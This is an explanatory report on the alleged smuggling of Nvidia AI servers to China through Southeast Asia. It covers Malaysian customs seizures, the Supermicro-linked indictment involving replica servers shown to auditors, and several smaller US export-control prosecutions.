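An officer whose job is to protect tax revenue has much less reason to open a carton that may contain computers than one that may contain cigarettes, which are heavily taxed in Malaysia. In August 2025 customs officers searched a warehouse in the same free zone and found 464,000 cigarettes described as "Courier Bags", according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes illicit ciggies, drugs and e-bikes in multiple cases* (2025). Customs believed that someone meant to bring them into Malaysia. The whole haul, with unpaid duties and taxes, was worth RM357,280, about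 half as much as one of the June servers.

American importers of GPU boards also pay no ordinary duty, but they may owe other tariffs depending on the country of origin. The mining boards came from China, so the importer had to pay an extra 25% under a separate tariff.

The false description saved no tax, so it makes most sense as a way around the permit rule. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, but it does require one to re-export American AI chips or move them through the country. The papers listed Malaysia as a transit stop, so the sender could not easily pretend that the servers were staying there. The remaining option was to hide what the goods were. If the papers had described AI servers in transit, an official could have asked for the permit.

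Zulkifli said the syndicate used Malaysia so that the goods would meet no restrictions on their way to the final destination. This may mean that a shipment to Malaysia attracted fewer questions at the departure airport than a direct flight to the real customer would have. Nobody outside the investigation can confirm this without knowing what the sender declared there.

### What the free zone is for

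Free zones exist to make it easier to ship goods through one country on the way to another. Suppose a distributor flies a pallet of hard disks from Japan to Kuala Lumpur to supply shops in Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam. If the disks formally entered Malaysia, the distributor might have to pay sales tax and then claim it back. In the free zone, its staff can split the pallet, repack the disks for each country and send them on without paying the tax.

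Malaysia's Free Zones Act 1990 allows non-retail trade, the splitting and grading of bulk goods, repacking, relabelling and transit in free commercial zones such as the one at the airport. A new label on a carton there may only be a safety notice in Thai. Smugglers benefit from these rules because repacking does not look suspicious where many warehouses do it every day.

Goods in the zone are exempt from Malaysia's duties and taxes but not from its other laws, including its drug laws and its permit rule for AI chips. Giving customs false information about such chips is an offence under the Customs Act 1967, as the trade ministry reminded companies in November. Under the free zone chapter of the Revised Kyoto Convention, an international treaty on customs procedures, customs may also check goods stored in free zones at any time.

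Customs does use this power at Kuala Lumpur. Besides the servers and the cigarettes, officers found 40 kg of methamphetamine inside an industrial machine at the zone's cargo terminal in October 2024. The Star's *Customs foils bid to smuggle syabu worth RM6.6mil hidden in industrial equipment* (2024) reported that the drugs were in transit from the Americas to the Gulf. The head of customs credited the find to a routine inspection and cooperation with Saudi Arabia.

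### What the papers contain

Warehouse operators in a free zone have to account for the goods they hold. Their records normally show when a consignment arrived, who owns or controls it, how many packages it contains, how the papers describe the goods and when they leave. Staff can count cartons and weigh pallets, but they usually have no reason to open a customer's boxes, so a false description on the papers is copied into the operator's records.

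A transit declaration is also short. The form varies by country, but it normally lists the sender, receiver and agent, the origin and destination, the flight, and the air waybill, which is the transport document that the airline or forwarder issues. It also includes the number of packages, their weight and a description of the contents. Some countries require a tariff code and a value as well.

The Revised Kyoto Convention lets traders use a commercial or transport document as the descriptive part of a transit declaration if it gives the necessary details. This saves honest traders from describing the same pallet again at every stop. But customs at the second airport may be reading a description written at the first, with nothing independent to check it against.

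Customs cannot open every box at a busy airport, so officers choose a small share to inspect. Many authorities use software that scores each consignment against a set of rules and past cases. The software has only the declared information and the authority's existing records on the companies and the route. It might add points for a sender with no trading history, an indirect route, a weight too high for the declared goods, or a known smuggler's address. Malaysian customs has not said whether such a score contributed to the two seizures.

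Software of this kind is good at finding contradictions. If a company that has only shipped frozen fish sends seven tonnes of "flower seeds" through an electronics warehouse, the details conflict, and an officer may want to inspect the shipment. "Computer components" would not stand out in this way at Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia makes and trades large quantities of electronics, and parts regularly arrive by air because they are valuable for their weight.

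A broad description also gives a customs officer less to check. An officer can look up a model number and compare it with a weight, a price and a list of controlled items, whereas "components" might be cheap cables or expensive processors. The United States and the European Union both publish examples of descriptions that are too vague to accept, such as "parts". Vague descriptions help smugglers only where officials accept them, and requiring the maker and model of every server or GPU in transit would make a false declaration easier to disprove.

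A precise false declaration can also work if it uses a real company's identity. In March 2024 officers found about 380 kg of suspected methamphetamine in tea packets at the airport's cargo complex. Free Malaysia Today's *Kastam rampas dadah RM12.54 juta di KLIA, belum ada tangkapan* (2024) reported that the papers described magnetic hard disks and named as exporter a real disk maker in the northern state of Kedah. Customs suspected that the smugglers had misused the company's name. The declared goods matched the company and its location, and a tip-off exposed the shipment.

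### How customs may have found the servers

The public record of the discoveries is brief. In both cases, officers inspected a warehouse and found that its contents did not match the papers. Officials did not say why they chose those warehouses on those days.

Nobody has reported a tip-off about the servers, but one is plausible, since a tip-off led officers to the hard-disk shipment and another brought American agents to the warehouse in New Jersey. The enforcement division's visit in June could equally have been a routine search.

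**Shipper history** is the best guess for why officers opened the October shipment. Customs had been investigating the June shipment for four months and had the forwarder's papers, so officers could have looked for companies, addresses or routes that reappeared. Aspalila's statement that the cases were linked is consistent with this, but she did not say whether officers suspected the link before they opened the boxes or found it afterwards.

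No official mentioned the shipment's weight. If the 72 servers were complete eight-GPU machines, they would weigh at least six tonnes before packaging. Dozens of identical heavy cartons are unusual for loose memory chips or network cards, but would be normal for unfinished servers, which can also count as components. The weight could therefore cast doubt on the declaration but would not prove it false.

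The declared value is not public, so its role is also an inference. A 100 kg server worth RM700,000 works out to RM7,000 per kilogram, and a 200 g phone that sells for RM2,000 works out to RM10,000 per kilogram. Even an accurate value would therefore not stand out among air shipments of electronics. A very low one might, if an officer knew what was in the box.

Reuters photographed officers with a pallet of the June servers, but customs did not say what the cartons looked like when officers found them. If the maker's name and model were still on the outside, anyone walking through the warehouse could have seen that "computer components" was a poor description. Officials have not mentioned anyone removing those marks, and their account gives no reason to assume it.

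Five days after the June seizure, customs officers in the same zone inspected six boxes wrapped in black plastic. The papers listed computer spare parts, but inside computer cases the officers found 4,760 vape cartridges they suspected contained methamphetamine. Zulkifli believed the sender had used a false address. Customs can check an address without opening a box, but he did not say whether officers had done so first, or whether the servers had made them more suspicious of computer parts.

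Officers needed different knowledge in the server cases than in the drug cases. An officer who finds suspected drugs inside a computer case can send them to a laboratory, and no travel document could make them lawful cargo. Servers can be shipped lawfully, so an officer who opens a carton of "computer components" and finds a server may take the mismatch for sloppy paperwork. To suspect a crime, the officer has to recognise that the server contains controlled chips, know that they need a permit to pass through Malaysia, and find that nobody has one.

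## How did servers sold to a company in Thailand reach China?

US prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes before they went to customers in China. Press reports place the buyer in Bangkok. When inspectors came to see the servers, the buyer's side allegedly showed them non-working replicas.

The papers at Kuala Lumpur airport misdescribed the cargo, but in the Thai case the main lie was about the buyer. The people who told it had to keep it up for months after each delivery, because both the seller and the US government could ask to see the servers.

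The seller was Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. Prosecutors have not charged it, and in the indictment they refer to it only as a US manufacturer. The indictment, made public on 19 March 2026, accuses three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

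### From the factory to an unmarked box

According to the Justice Department, Liaw and Chang worked closely with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives at the Southeast Asian buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order particular servers in its own name. The group allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them, while the sales papers named Company-1 as the end user.

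The group needed Supermicro's staff to approve these sales. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records and sent false messages claiming that Company-1 would run the hardware itself.

Workers in the United States assembled many of the machines. Supermicro shipped them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. The stop in Taiwan was ordinary, since Supermicro also manufactures there. Up to this point, the transport papers could have been accurate, because the cartons held Supermicro servers, Supermicro had sent them, and the receiver was the firm that had ordered them. If Company-1 had really been the end user, neither delivery would have needed a licence under the rules of the time.

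The physical disguise began after delivery, when the logistics company moved the servers into unmarked boxes. This was simpler than using the SANDKYAN labels. With a plain box, cargo handlers have no product name to look up and investigators have no invented brand to search for. The route and customs description for the last leg to China are not public, so it is unclear whether anyone also lied to customs about the contents. The shipments were unlawful either way, because neither Supermicro nor the defendants had a licence to send the servers to China.

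Repacking the real servers may also have freed their original boxes for the replicas. Prosecutors say that the replicas later went into the manufacturer's own boxes, but they have not explained where those boxes came from.

### The $2.5 billion and the $510 million

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That is the value of its purchases, though many headlines treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors have put a figure on only one diversion, in which at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They clearly believe that more went, since they describe a scheme that lasted for years. They have not said publicly how much of the $2.5 billion, if any, stayed in Southeast Asia.

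Neither sum comes with a server count, but the servers that Malaysian customs seized in 2026 give a rough guide to price, at about $180,000 each in June and $400,000 each in October. At those prices, $510 million would buy between 1,300 and 2,800 servers, and $2.5 billion would buy between 6,000 and 14,000.

The head of the FBI's New York office gave a lower number, "hundreds of servers", in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. In the New York prosecutors' version, the same official says "significant quantities" instead. Hundreds looks too low, since even 900 servers would have to cost more than $560,000 each to reach $510 million.

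The $510 million in servers moved in a rush before the middle of May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to require licences for sales to Thailand. The Trump administration dropped the rule only days before it was due to take effect. A smuggler had good reason to ship as much as possible before the deadline, but an honest Thai buyer would have hurried too, so the rush by itself was weak evidence of a crime.

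### OBON and Alibaba

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the buyer, Company-1, is OBON Corp., a Bangkok firm little known outside the technology business, and that the Chinese internet company Alibaba was one of several final customers. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report. US authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing.

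The evidence that OBON is Company-1 is better than the evidence about Alibaba. Besides its unnamed sources, Bloomberg had import records from a commercial data service, and they fit the indictment's account of Company-1. OBON's imports under the code used for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Supermicro paused shipments to Company-1. They picked up in 2025, climbed sharply in April and May, and slowed again before a review that August. Two unrelated companies could share this pattern, but that is unlikely.

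The claim that Alibaba received smuggled GPUs has no such support. It rests on anonymous sources, although some later articles repeat it as established fact. Alibaba denies it, saying that it has no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or any brokers in the case, and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. US law generally allows Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries, and Alibaba is known to do so. Its use of GPUs abroad is therefore not evidence that it received smuggled ones.

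OBON has not commented publicly. The telephone number on its website no longer worked, nobody answered Bloomberg's email, and staff at its office building turned a reporter away. The building's directory listed Siam AI, which runs Thailand's best-known AI cloud service and was the first Thai firm to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. OBON announced in May 2024 that it was setting up the Siam AI cloud. Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, who led OBON at the time, now leads Siam AI.

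Ratanaphon told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI and could not comment on OBON's business. Siam AI says it is not involved, imports GPUs for its own use and does not share an office with OBON. A person who knows Siam AI's operations said OBON was one of several suppliers of its servers in Thailand. If that is true and OBON is Company-1, some of the $2.5 billion in hardware may have stayed in Thailand lawfully.

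### Pauses that did not last

Company-1 brought Supermicro nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2024. The speed of that growth raised doubts among Supermicro's compliance staff, who audited Company-1 and paused shipments that October. They paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. Prosecutors say that within weeks, about five times as much hardware as Company-1 had bought in the June 2024 quarter was on its way to China.

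| Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Supermicro audits Company-1 and pauses shipments | Shipments resume |
| April 2025 | Supermicro pauses shipments again | Supermicro soon lifts the hold |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly go to China | Nobody stops them |
| August 2025 | Supermicro's auditors review Company-1's stock | They record 2,107 servers, allegedly replicas |
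| Several days later | BIS asks for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 | The hold is still in force in March 2026 |
| December 2025 | The Commerce Department inspects Company-1's stock | The group allegedly presents the replicas again |

Prosecutors say the early holds ended quickly partly because Liaw and Chang worked to get them lifted and to weaken the audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, and helped produce false lease agreements that made it look as though the company had rented enough data-centre space for its servers.

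If these claims are true, the people vouching for the customer included a co-founder who sat on the board and a manager in the office nearest to the deliveries. Compliance staff would have found it hard to treat their assurances like a stranger's. They also had a commercial reason to hope that the customer was genuine. Company-1 was at one point Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer, and The Wire China estimates that it provided 5% of what Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025.

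### The August audit

Supermicro's compliance team ordered another review in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the servers had gone to China by then, and that the defendants staged thousands of replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing them.

The audit recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. These were probably only part of what Company-1 had bought, because $2.5 billion spread over 2,107 servers would be almost $1.2 million each, several times the likely price of an eight-GPU server.

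At least one auditor did not inspect the machines in person. The indictment alleges that this auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 while Sun sent the auditor photographs and videos of the staged servers, the Californian television station KEYT reported. Sun, who had an interest in the result, thus chose what the auditor saw, and the replicas only had to look right in those images.

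Several days after the audit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The agency's reason is not public. It may have been acting on information it already had, because a count in which all the servers seemed present would not have prompted the request.

### The hair dryer

In December 2025 US officials went to inspect Company-1's servers. The Commerce Department calls this a post-shipment verification, a visit to a foreign buyer after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the declared user has them.

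Surveillance video from 18 December, the day before the inspection, allegedly shows Sun and another broker taking replicas out of their boxes and using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers. The men then attached labels and stickers to the replicas and cartons, and packed the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. The Justice Department says that some of these replicas had already been used in the August audit.

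Many news outlets reported that the men took the stickers from genuine servers and put them on the copies. The Justice Department describes the men removing and attaching labels but does not identify the machines the labels came from. It says the genuine servers had already left for China, so the men may have been moving stickers from one replica or box to another. They might have needed to do this if the officials had asked for serial numbers other than those the auditors saw in August. Prosecutors have not explained this publicly.

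According to the indictment, Sun answered questions during the inspection while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm. That role would have given an outside broker a reason to be in the warehouse. Sun also gave false answers to a Commerce Department officer, which are evidence of deceit separate from any false labels.

It is unclear whether the display fooled anyone. Prosecutors describe it only as an attempt to pass the inspection, and the hold on shipments was still in force in March, when the charges became public. Prosecutors have not said how they obtained the camera footage or whether the officials already suspected the servers on the day of the inspection.

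### What a matching sticker proves

The auditors and the government inspectors had nearly the same task, which was to check whether the buyer still had the servers Supermicro had sold it. Counting stickers shows only that the warehouse holds as many labelled objects as there are numbers on the list, and that the numbers on the stickers match those on the list.

Matching serial numbers to the list did not prove that the genuine servers were there, because a sticker can be removed and a number can be copied. Company-1 knew every number on the list from the genuine servers it had received, so it could produce a perfect match without a working server in the building. An auditor in Thailand could not see that the original server was already running in China.

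The check could still catch a careless smuggler, since a missing number, a duplicate or a warehouse with too few boxes would have shown that something was wrong. But a well-prepared smuggler could produce the same full match as an honest buyer.

Storage made the deception easier. A running server draws power, gives off heat, makes noise and sends data over a network, but even a genuine server does none of these things in a warehouse, so a silent replica raises no suspicion. There is no public evidence that anyone switched on a machine during either visit, and a replica could not have started. Other checks can test the hardware itself, but they take more time and need the buyer's cooperation.

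The warehouse was also the weakest part of Company-1's story, because the highly sought-after servers it had bought were sitting there in boxes.

### A hundred megawatts

Critics think that Nvidia and Supermicro should have asked where Company-1 could run its servers. In the account given by Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, officials say OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space for its purchases and did not have it. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a project of that size would have been national news.

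A rough calculation supports the 100-megawatt figure. An eight-GPU server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load with H100s and about 14 with B200s. Excluding cooling, the servers would need almost 90 megawatts if the $2.5 billion bought about 6,000 of the newer, more expensive B200 machines, or about 140 if it bought 14,000 H100 machines. Some of the hardware might have gone to other users in Thailand, as Siam AI's reported purchases suggest, but the country had little spare capacity for thousands of such servers.

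Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson said that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America", not a red flag. Nvidia argued that a young company can borrow against its servers, and that owning them helps it secure data-centre space.

This argument has some merit, because cloud start-ups do order GPUs before their buildings are ready, and lenders do accept GPUs as security. Requiring a finished data centre before any server purchase would have stopped many lawful projects. But the argument explains a gap of some months between purchase and installation much better than it explains purchases on this scale over two years. Servers in storage earn nothing and lose value each time Nvidia releases a faster generation, so a company that had borrowed to buy them would want to switch them on quickly.

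The allegedly false leases bear on both sides of the dispute. Someone would forge a lease only if they thought the buyer had to show that it had data-centre capacity, so Supermicro's staff must have required this, or the people trying to deceive them must have thought they did. But the leases also show that a seller who asked about capacity could have received convincing documents. To learn more, someone would have had to telephone the landlord or visit the site.

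Nvidia was one step further from the buyer than Supermicro, which took the orders and could have refused them. US authorities have not accused Nvidia of helping smugglers, and the company says its own checks have led to prosecutions, including that of a separate group that planned to use Thailand. Daniel Remler, formerly head of AI policy at the State Department, said he never got a straight answer about how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia unless they were serving customers in China. Chinese companies lawfully rent computing power in the region, which is part of the explanation. But that does not answer the question about OBON, which was where its servers were running.

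One of the accused has admitted conspiring to get Nvidia servers to China, and the network allegedly built thousands of replicas to hide the trade. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's argument that Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle its hardware because Huawei and others now make better chips.

### What Supermicro says its managers knew

Supermicro first responded in March 2026 by putting its two accused employees on leave and ending its relationship with Sun. In a letter to investors that month, its chief executive, Charles Liang, presented the company as a victim of the scheme. In May he told analysts that nobody at Supermicro had taken part except the people prosecutors had charged, Bloomberg reported.

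On 20 August, Supermicro (2026) announced the result of an internal investigation led by two independent directors, with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. The investigators found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" had known of the alleged scheme, or that the company had itself diverted restricted products. They also did not find that it had directly sold controlled goods to known restricted parties or places.

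These findings would be correct even if every allegation in the indictment were true. Liaw is not a current manager, though he was a senior vice president and a director until the day the charges became public. Company-1 was not a known restricted party, and a sale to Southeast Asia is not a direct sale to China. The findings clear Liang and his present colleagues of knowledge, as far as the investigators could tell, but leave open how much other staff knew.

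The company took action against employees in sales, technical support and business development, dismissing some, for failing to follow its policies or code of conduct. It did not accuse them of smuggling, so this does not directly contradict what Liang said in May. But the investigators found misconduct by people other than the three defendants.

Supermicro also said that its compliance personnel had acted in good faith. This is harder to reconcile with the indictment, which alleges that one auditor accepted entertainment from the buyer during an audit. Both could be true if the auditor worked for an outside firm, or if the company regards accepting the entertainment as poor judgment rather than bad faith.

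Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that the announcement did not mention Liaw by name, the federal grand jury that had demanded documents from the company, or the four employees whom Taiwanese authorities had detained for questioning in July. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, has also demanded records about customers, including the buyer in the indictment. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the company's message as "nothing to see here".

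Supermicro's 2024 internal investigation is a reason for caution about the 2026 one. Completed in the year the company's auditor, EY, resigned partway through an audit, it covered 11 export transactions. It found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion, but the scheme was under way at the time, according to the dates in the indictment. The 2026 investigators had much more to go on, since they knew which customer to examine. They reviewed the transactions in the indictment and those of "a selection" of other buyers of restricted products, so their findings do not cover all such sales.

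Supermicro says it has adopted all the directors' recommendations for its compliance programme and is cooperating with the authorities. Shareholders are suing the company, claiming it hid its dependence on illicit sales to China.

### The three defendants

Sun first pleaded not guilty. On 8 October 2026, he changed his plea in a Manhattan federal court under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). According to The Indian Express, he admitted four conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The March indictment contained only the first three counts.

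A conspiracy needs at least two people, so Sun has admitted agreeing with someone else to break the law, but this does not establish that the other person was Liaw. Press accounts of the plea do not make clear whether Sun accepted details such as the $2.5 billion total or the number of replicas.

EconoTimes dates the plea agreement 12 November, five weeks after Sun entered his plea. Defendants normally sign these agreements before pleading, and reports in October already mentioned a deal. The November date may be when the agreement was filed with the court, or it may be the date of a revised version. The agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

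Liaw pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. He faces up to 20 years in prison on the export control count and up to five on each of the other two. Judge Edgardo Ramos originally set his trial for 2 November 2026. In June the court moved it to March 2027, according to *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026). Liaw's lawyer had disclosed the grand jury's demand for Supermicro documents and argued that they might help the defence.

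Some later articles, including Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, still gave the November date. According to the most recent report, from 1 December, Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. The report does not call that hearing a trial, but the date may mean the court has postponed the trial again. Sun's sentencing comes after both the March and May dates, so prosecutors could call him as a witness before he is sentenced.

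Chang lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, and remains a fugitive. Bloomberg's May article says he pleaded not guilty, which must be a mistake, because he had not come to court to enter a plea. The United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty, so he is unlikely to be tried in New York unless he travels there or to a country that would hand him over. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reported that Taiwan's prosecutors have charged nine people over a different set of Supermicro servers.

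## How did smaller networks use Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as stated destinations?

The Supermicro case is the largest, but prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described several other groups that allegedly sent GPUs to China through Southeast Asia. These groups mostly relied on falsely stating, on an order form or export declaration, that the hardware was going to a country where it could be shipped without a US licence, and none is accused of building replica servers.

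That statement determined whether BIS reviewed the sale beforehand. An exporter who applies for a licence must describe the customer to BIS before shipping, and an official can refuse. Until November 2026, an exporter who named a non-Chinese customer in Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore or Indonesia did not have to go through this review. The seller's compliance staff might still ask questions, and the exporter still had to file a declaration with the US government, but in both cases the information came from the person with a reason to lie. The exports were still unlawful if the hardware was meant for China from the start.

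Four of the cases below are American and one is Taiwanese. Only the Los Angeles case against ALX Solutions appears to have produced a guilty plea.

### A property company in Tampa

Prosecutors have charged four people who they say worked together from September 2023 to November 2025 to send GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of them, Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li, owned Janford Realtor in Tampa, Florida, and used it as a front to buy the GPUs. Despite its name, the company never handled a property deal. The other two are Jing "Harry" Chen, who was in the United States on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama.

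According to the indictment, Ho, Chen and Li first looked for customers in China who wanted Nvidia GPUs, then placed orders through Janford and another American company (Fortune, 2025). Raymond was one of the suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* identifies his company as Bitworks, an AI hardware distributor.

Raymond's alleged role removed a check on the buyer. Anyone selling GPUs to Bitworks saw an American hardware dealer making an ordinary purchase. If prosecutors are right, Bitworks' owner already knew why Janford, a property company, wanted data-centre GPUs, so Bitworks could sell to it without asking. The false papers only had to satisfy people further along, including the US authorities. John Eisenberg, who heads the Justice Department's National Security Division, said the group had falsified paperwork and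 made up contracts.

In May 2025 Ho tried to change the company's name to "Janford AI Solutions Realty", apparently because the existing name was awkward, according to Fox 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. By then the group had allegedly completed two exports, which took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines with H100s (the Justice Department calls the machines supercomputers) and one of 50 loose H200s. The government wants to keep the H200s, so agents presumably have them.

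The Justice Department says the $3.89 million in this case is the money that the group received by wire from China to pay for the scheme, and that reading fits best. Fox 13 reported it as roughly what the defendants made from the scheme, and Tom's Hardware as the value of the hardware. At the prices in the other cases, the goods in all four shipments would have been worth about $7 million.

Many of the charges concern money because of the wires. Ho faces nine counts of money laundering and Raymond seven, and they share a conspiracy count. Under American law, sending money into the country to promote certain crimes is laundering, even if the money was clean.

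How investigators first came to suspect Janford is not public. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, told Fox 13 that he would be "naive" to think the case was an isolated incident. No plea, trial or sentence has been publicly reported, and EconoTimes still described the facts as allegations on 1 December 2026. Raymond lost a job offer because of the arrest. Corvex, an AI cloud company that had used him as a consultant and was about to employ him, told Fortune that it had withdrawn the offer.

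### A customer missing from its address

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, near Los Angeles. They founded it shortly after the first licence requirement, and prosecutors say it exported controlled GPUs to China from October 2022 to July 2025. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025) lists a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

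Export papers commonly name a forwarder as the recipient, because forwarders receive goods on behalf of customers. But such papers show where a shipment will arrive without identifying who will use the hardware. ALX also allegedly mislabeled the December 2024 shipment, misstating how US rules applied to the GPUs inside.

ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024, according to The Sun Malaysia, and falsely declared that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. A 2023 invoice for $28,453,855 named a company in Singapore. US export control officers stationed there could not confirm that the shipment had arrived and found no such company at the address on the invoice.

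The invoice seems too high for 200 H100s, which would have cost less than $5 million at the price Hao Global paid Lenovo. Either it covered much more than those GPUs, or some of the 200 "chips" were complete servers. Geng and Yang are also accused of exporting Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming but powerful enough to need a licence for export to China.

The payments did not match the paperwork either. Investigators found that the companies receiving the goods in Singapore and Malaysia had never paid ALX for them. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid instead, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. Trading companies often settle bills for one another, so a single third-party payment is weak evidence, but that practice is less likely to explain 21 shipments with no payment from any recipient.

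In late July 2025 agents searched the El Monte office and took the defendants' phones. According to prosecutors, the phones held messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to get around US law. Agents arrested Yang that weekend, and Geng surrendered the same day.

On 16 January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, 2026). The court, the goods and the sum match the ALX case, so the defendant was probably Geng or Yang. On 12 June a judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). This was probably the same person.

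The sentence is much shorter than the 20-year maximum in the original complaint. The extra day helps the prisoner because federal inmates can earn time off for good behaviour only on sentences longer than a year.

### Twenty-seven servers and an email

Greg Lui's alleged scheme was much bigger. Agents arrested Lui, who owned Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, Los Angeles County, on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors say the real customers included the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

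Lui and others allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Forwarding companies then took the servers, which contained A100s and H100s, from those two countries to China.

The best-documented order was for 27 servers with H100 GPUs, priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list shows the servers leaving the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone on to China.

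The writer's reason for telling an official this is unclear. Malaysia did not yet require a permit to send American AI chips onward, so the writer may have seen no risk in it. The email is still strong evidence because it came from inside the network and contradicts the stated destination. It also means a Malaysian official had heard about the diversion, though US prosecutors have not said whether the official had asked about the servers or passed the answer to anyone.

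At the price of those 27 machines, $300 million would buy a little over 1,000 servers. The real number may be higher because servers with A100s cost less.

The money took a less obvious route than in the ALX case. In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million, well over half the value of the alleged exports, from two shipping companies in Malaysia. A bank or supplier would have seen payments coming from the servers' stated destination. But the senders were unusual, because shipping companies normally charge for moving other people's goods and few have a reason to spend $176 million on computers.

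Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* and Khaleej Times' *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) give different maximum sentences for Lui, 20 and 50 years. The figures can both be right, because 20 years is the most he could get on any one count and 50 is the total. He faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls (up to 20 years), smuggling (up to 10) and conspiring to launder money (up to 20). Lui first appeared in court on the day of his arrest, and prosecutors have not yet proved the charges.

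### A $170 million order that never shipped

According to the charges, the group around Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy 1,250 servers but did not get any.

Zheng lived in Hong Kong, Kelly in New York State and English in Atlanta. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* dates their plan to about May 2023. In October, English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million, saying he was acting for a company in Thailand. 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a form certifying that the servers were not going to China.

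The stated buyer in this case was in Southeast Asia, whereas Janford, ALX and Earthmade were American companies that bought the hardware and then exported it. The Thai name gave the supplier a complete explanation at the time of sale, but the supplier then had reason to ask about a company whose name the three men were only using. In June, Kelly had written to the others that someone needed more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. When he pointed out that CDW, a large American computer reseller, had a nice website and published earnings reports, English answered, "I fake these weeks ago."

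English paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024. The supplier then scheduled a compliance review, and English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The supplier replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among the recipients. It reminded English that American firms may not sell to businesses headquartered in China.

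If Zheng's company was the real customer, the November 2023 rules by then barred the supplier from sending it the servers without a licence, even to a Thai data centre, because of where the company had its headquarters.

In early February the chip maker tried but failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through. The Justice Department does not name the chip maker, but Nvidia has said its checks helped expose a group that planned to use Thailand, a description that fits this case.

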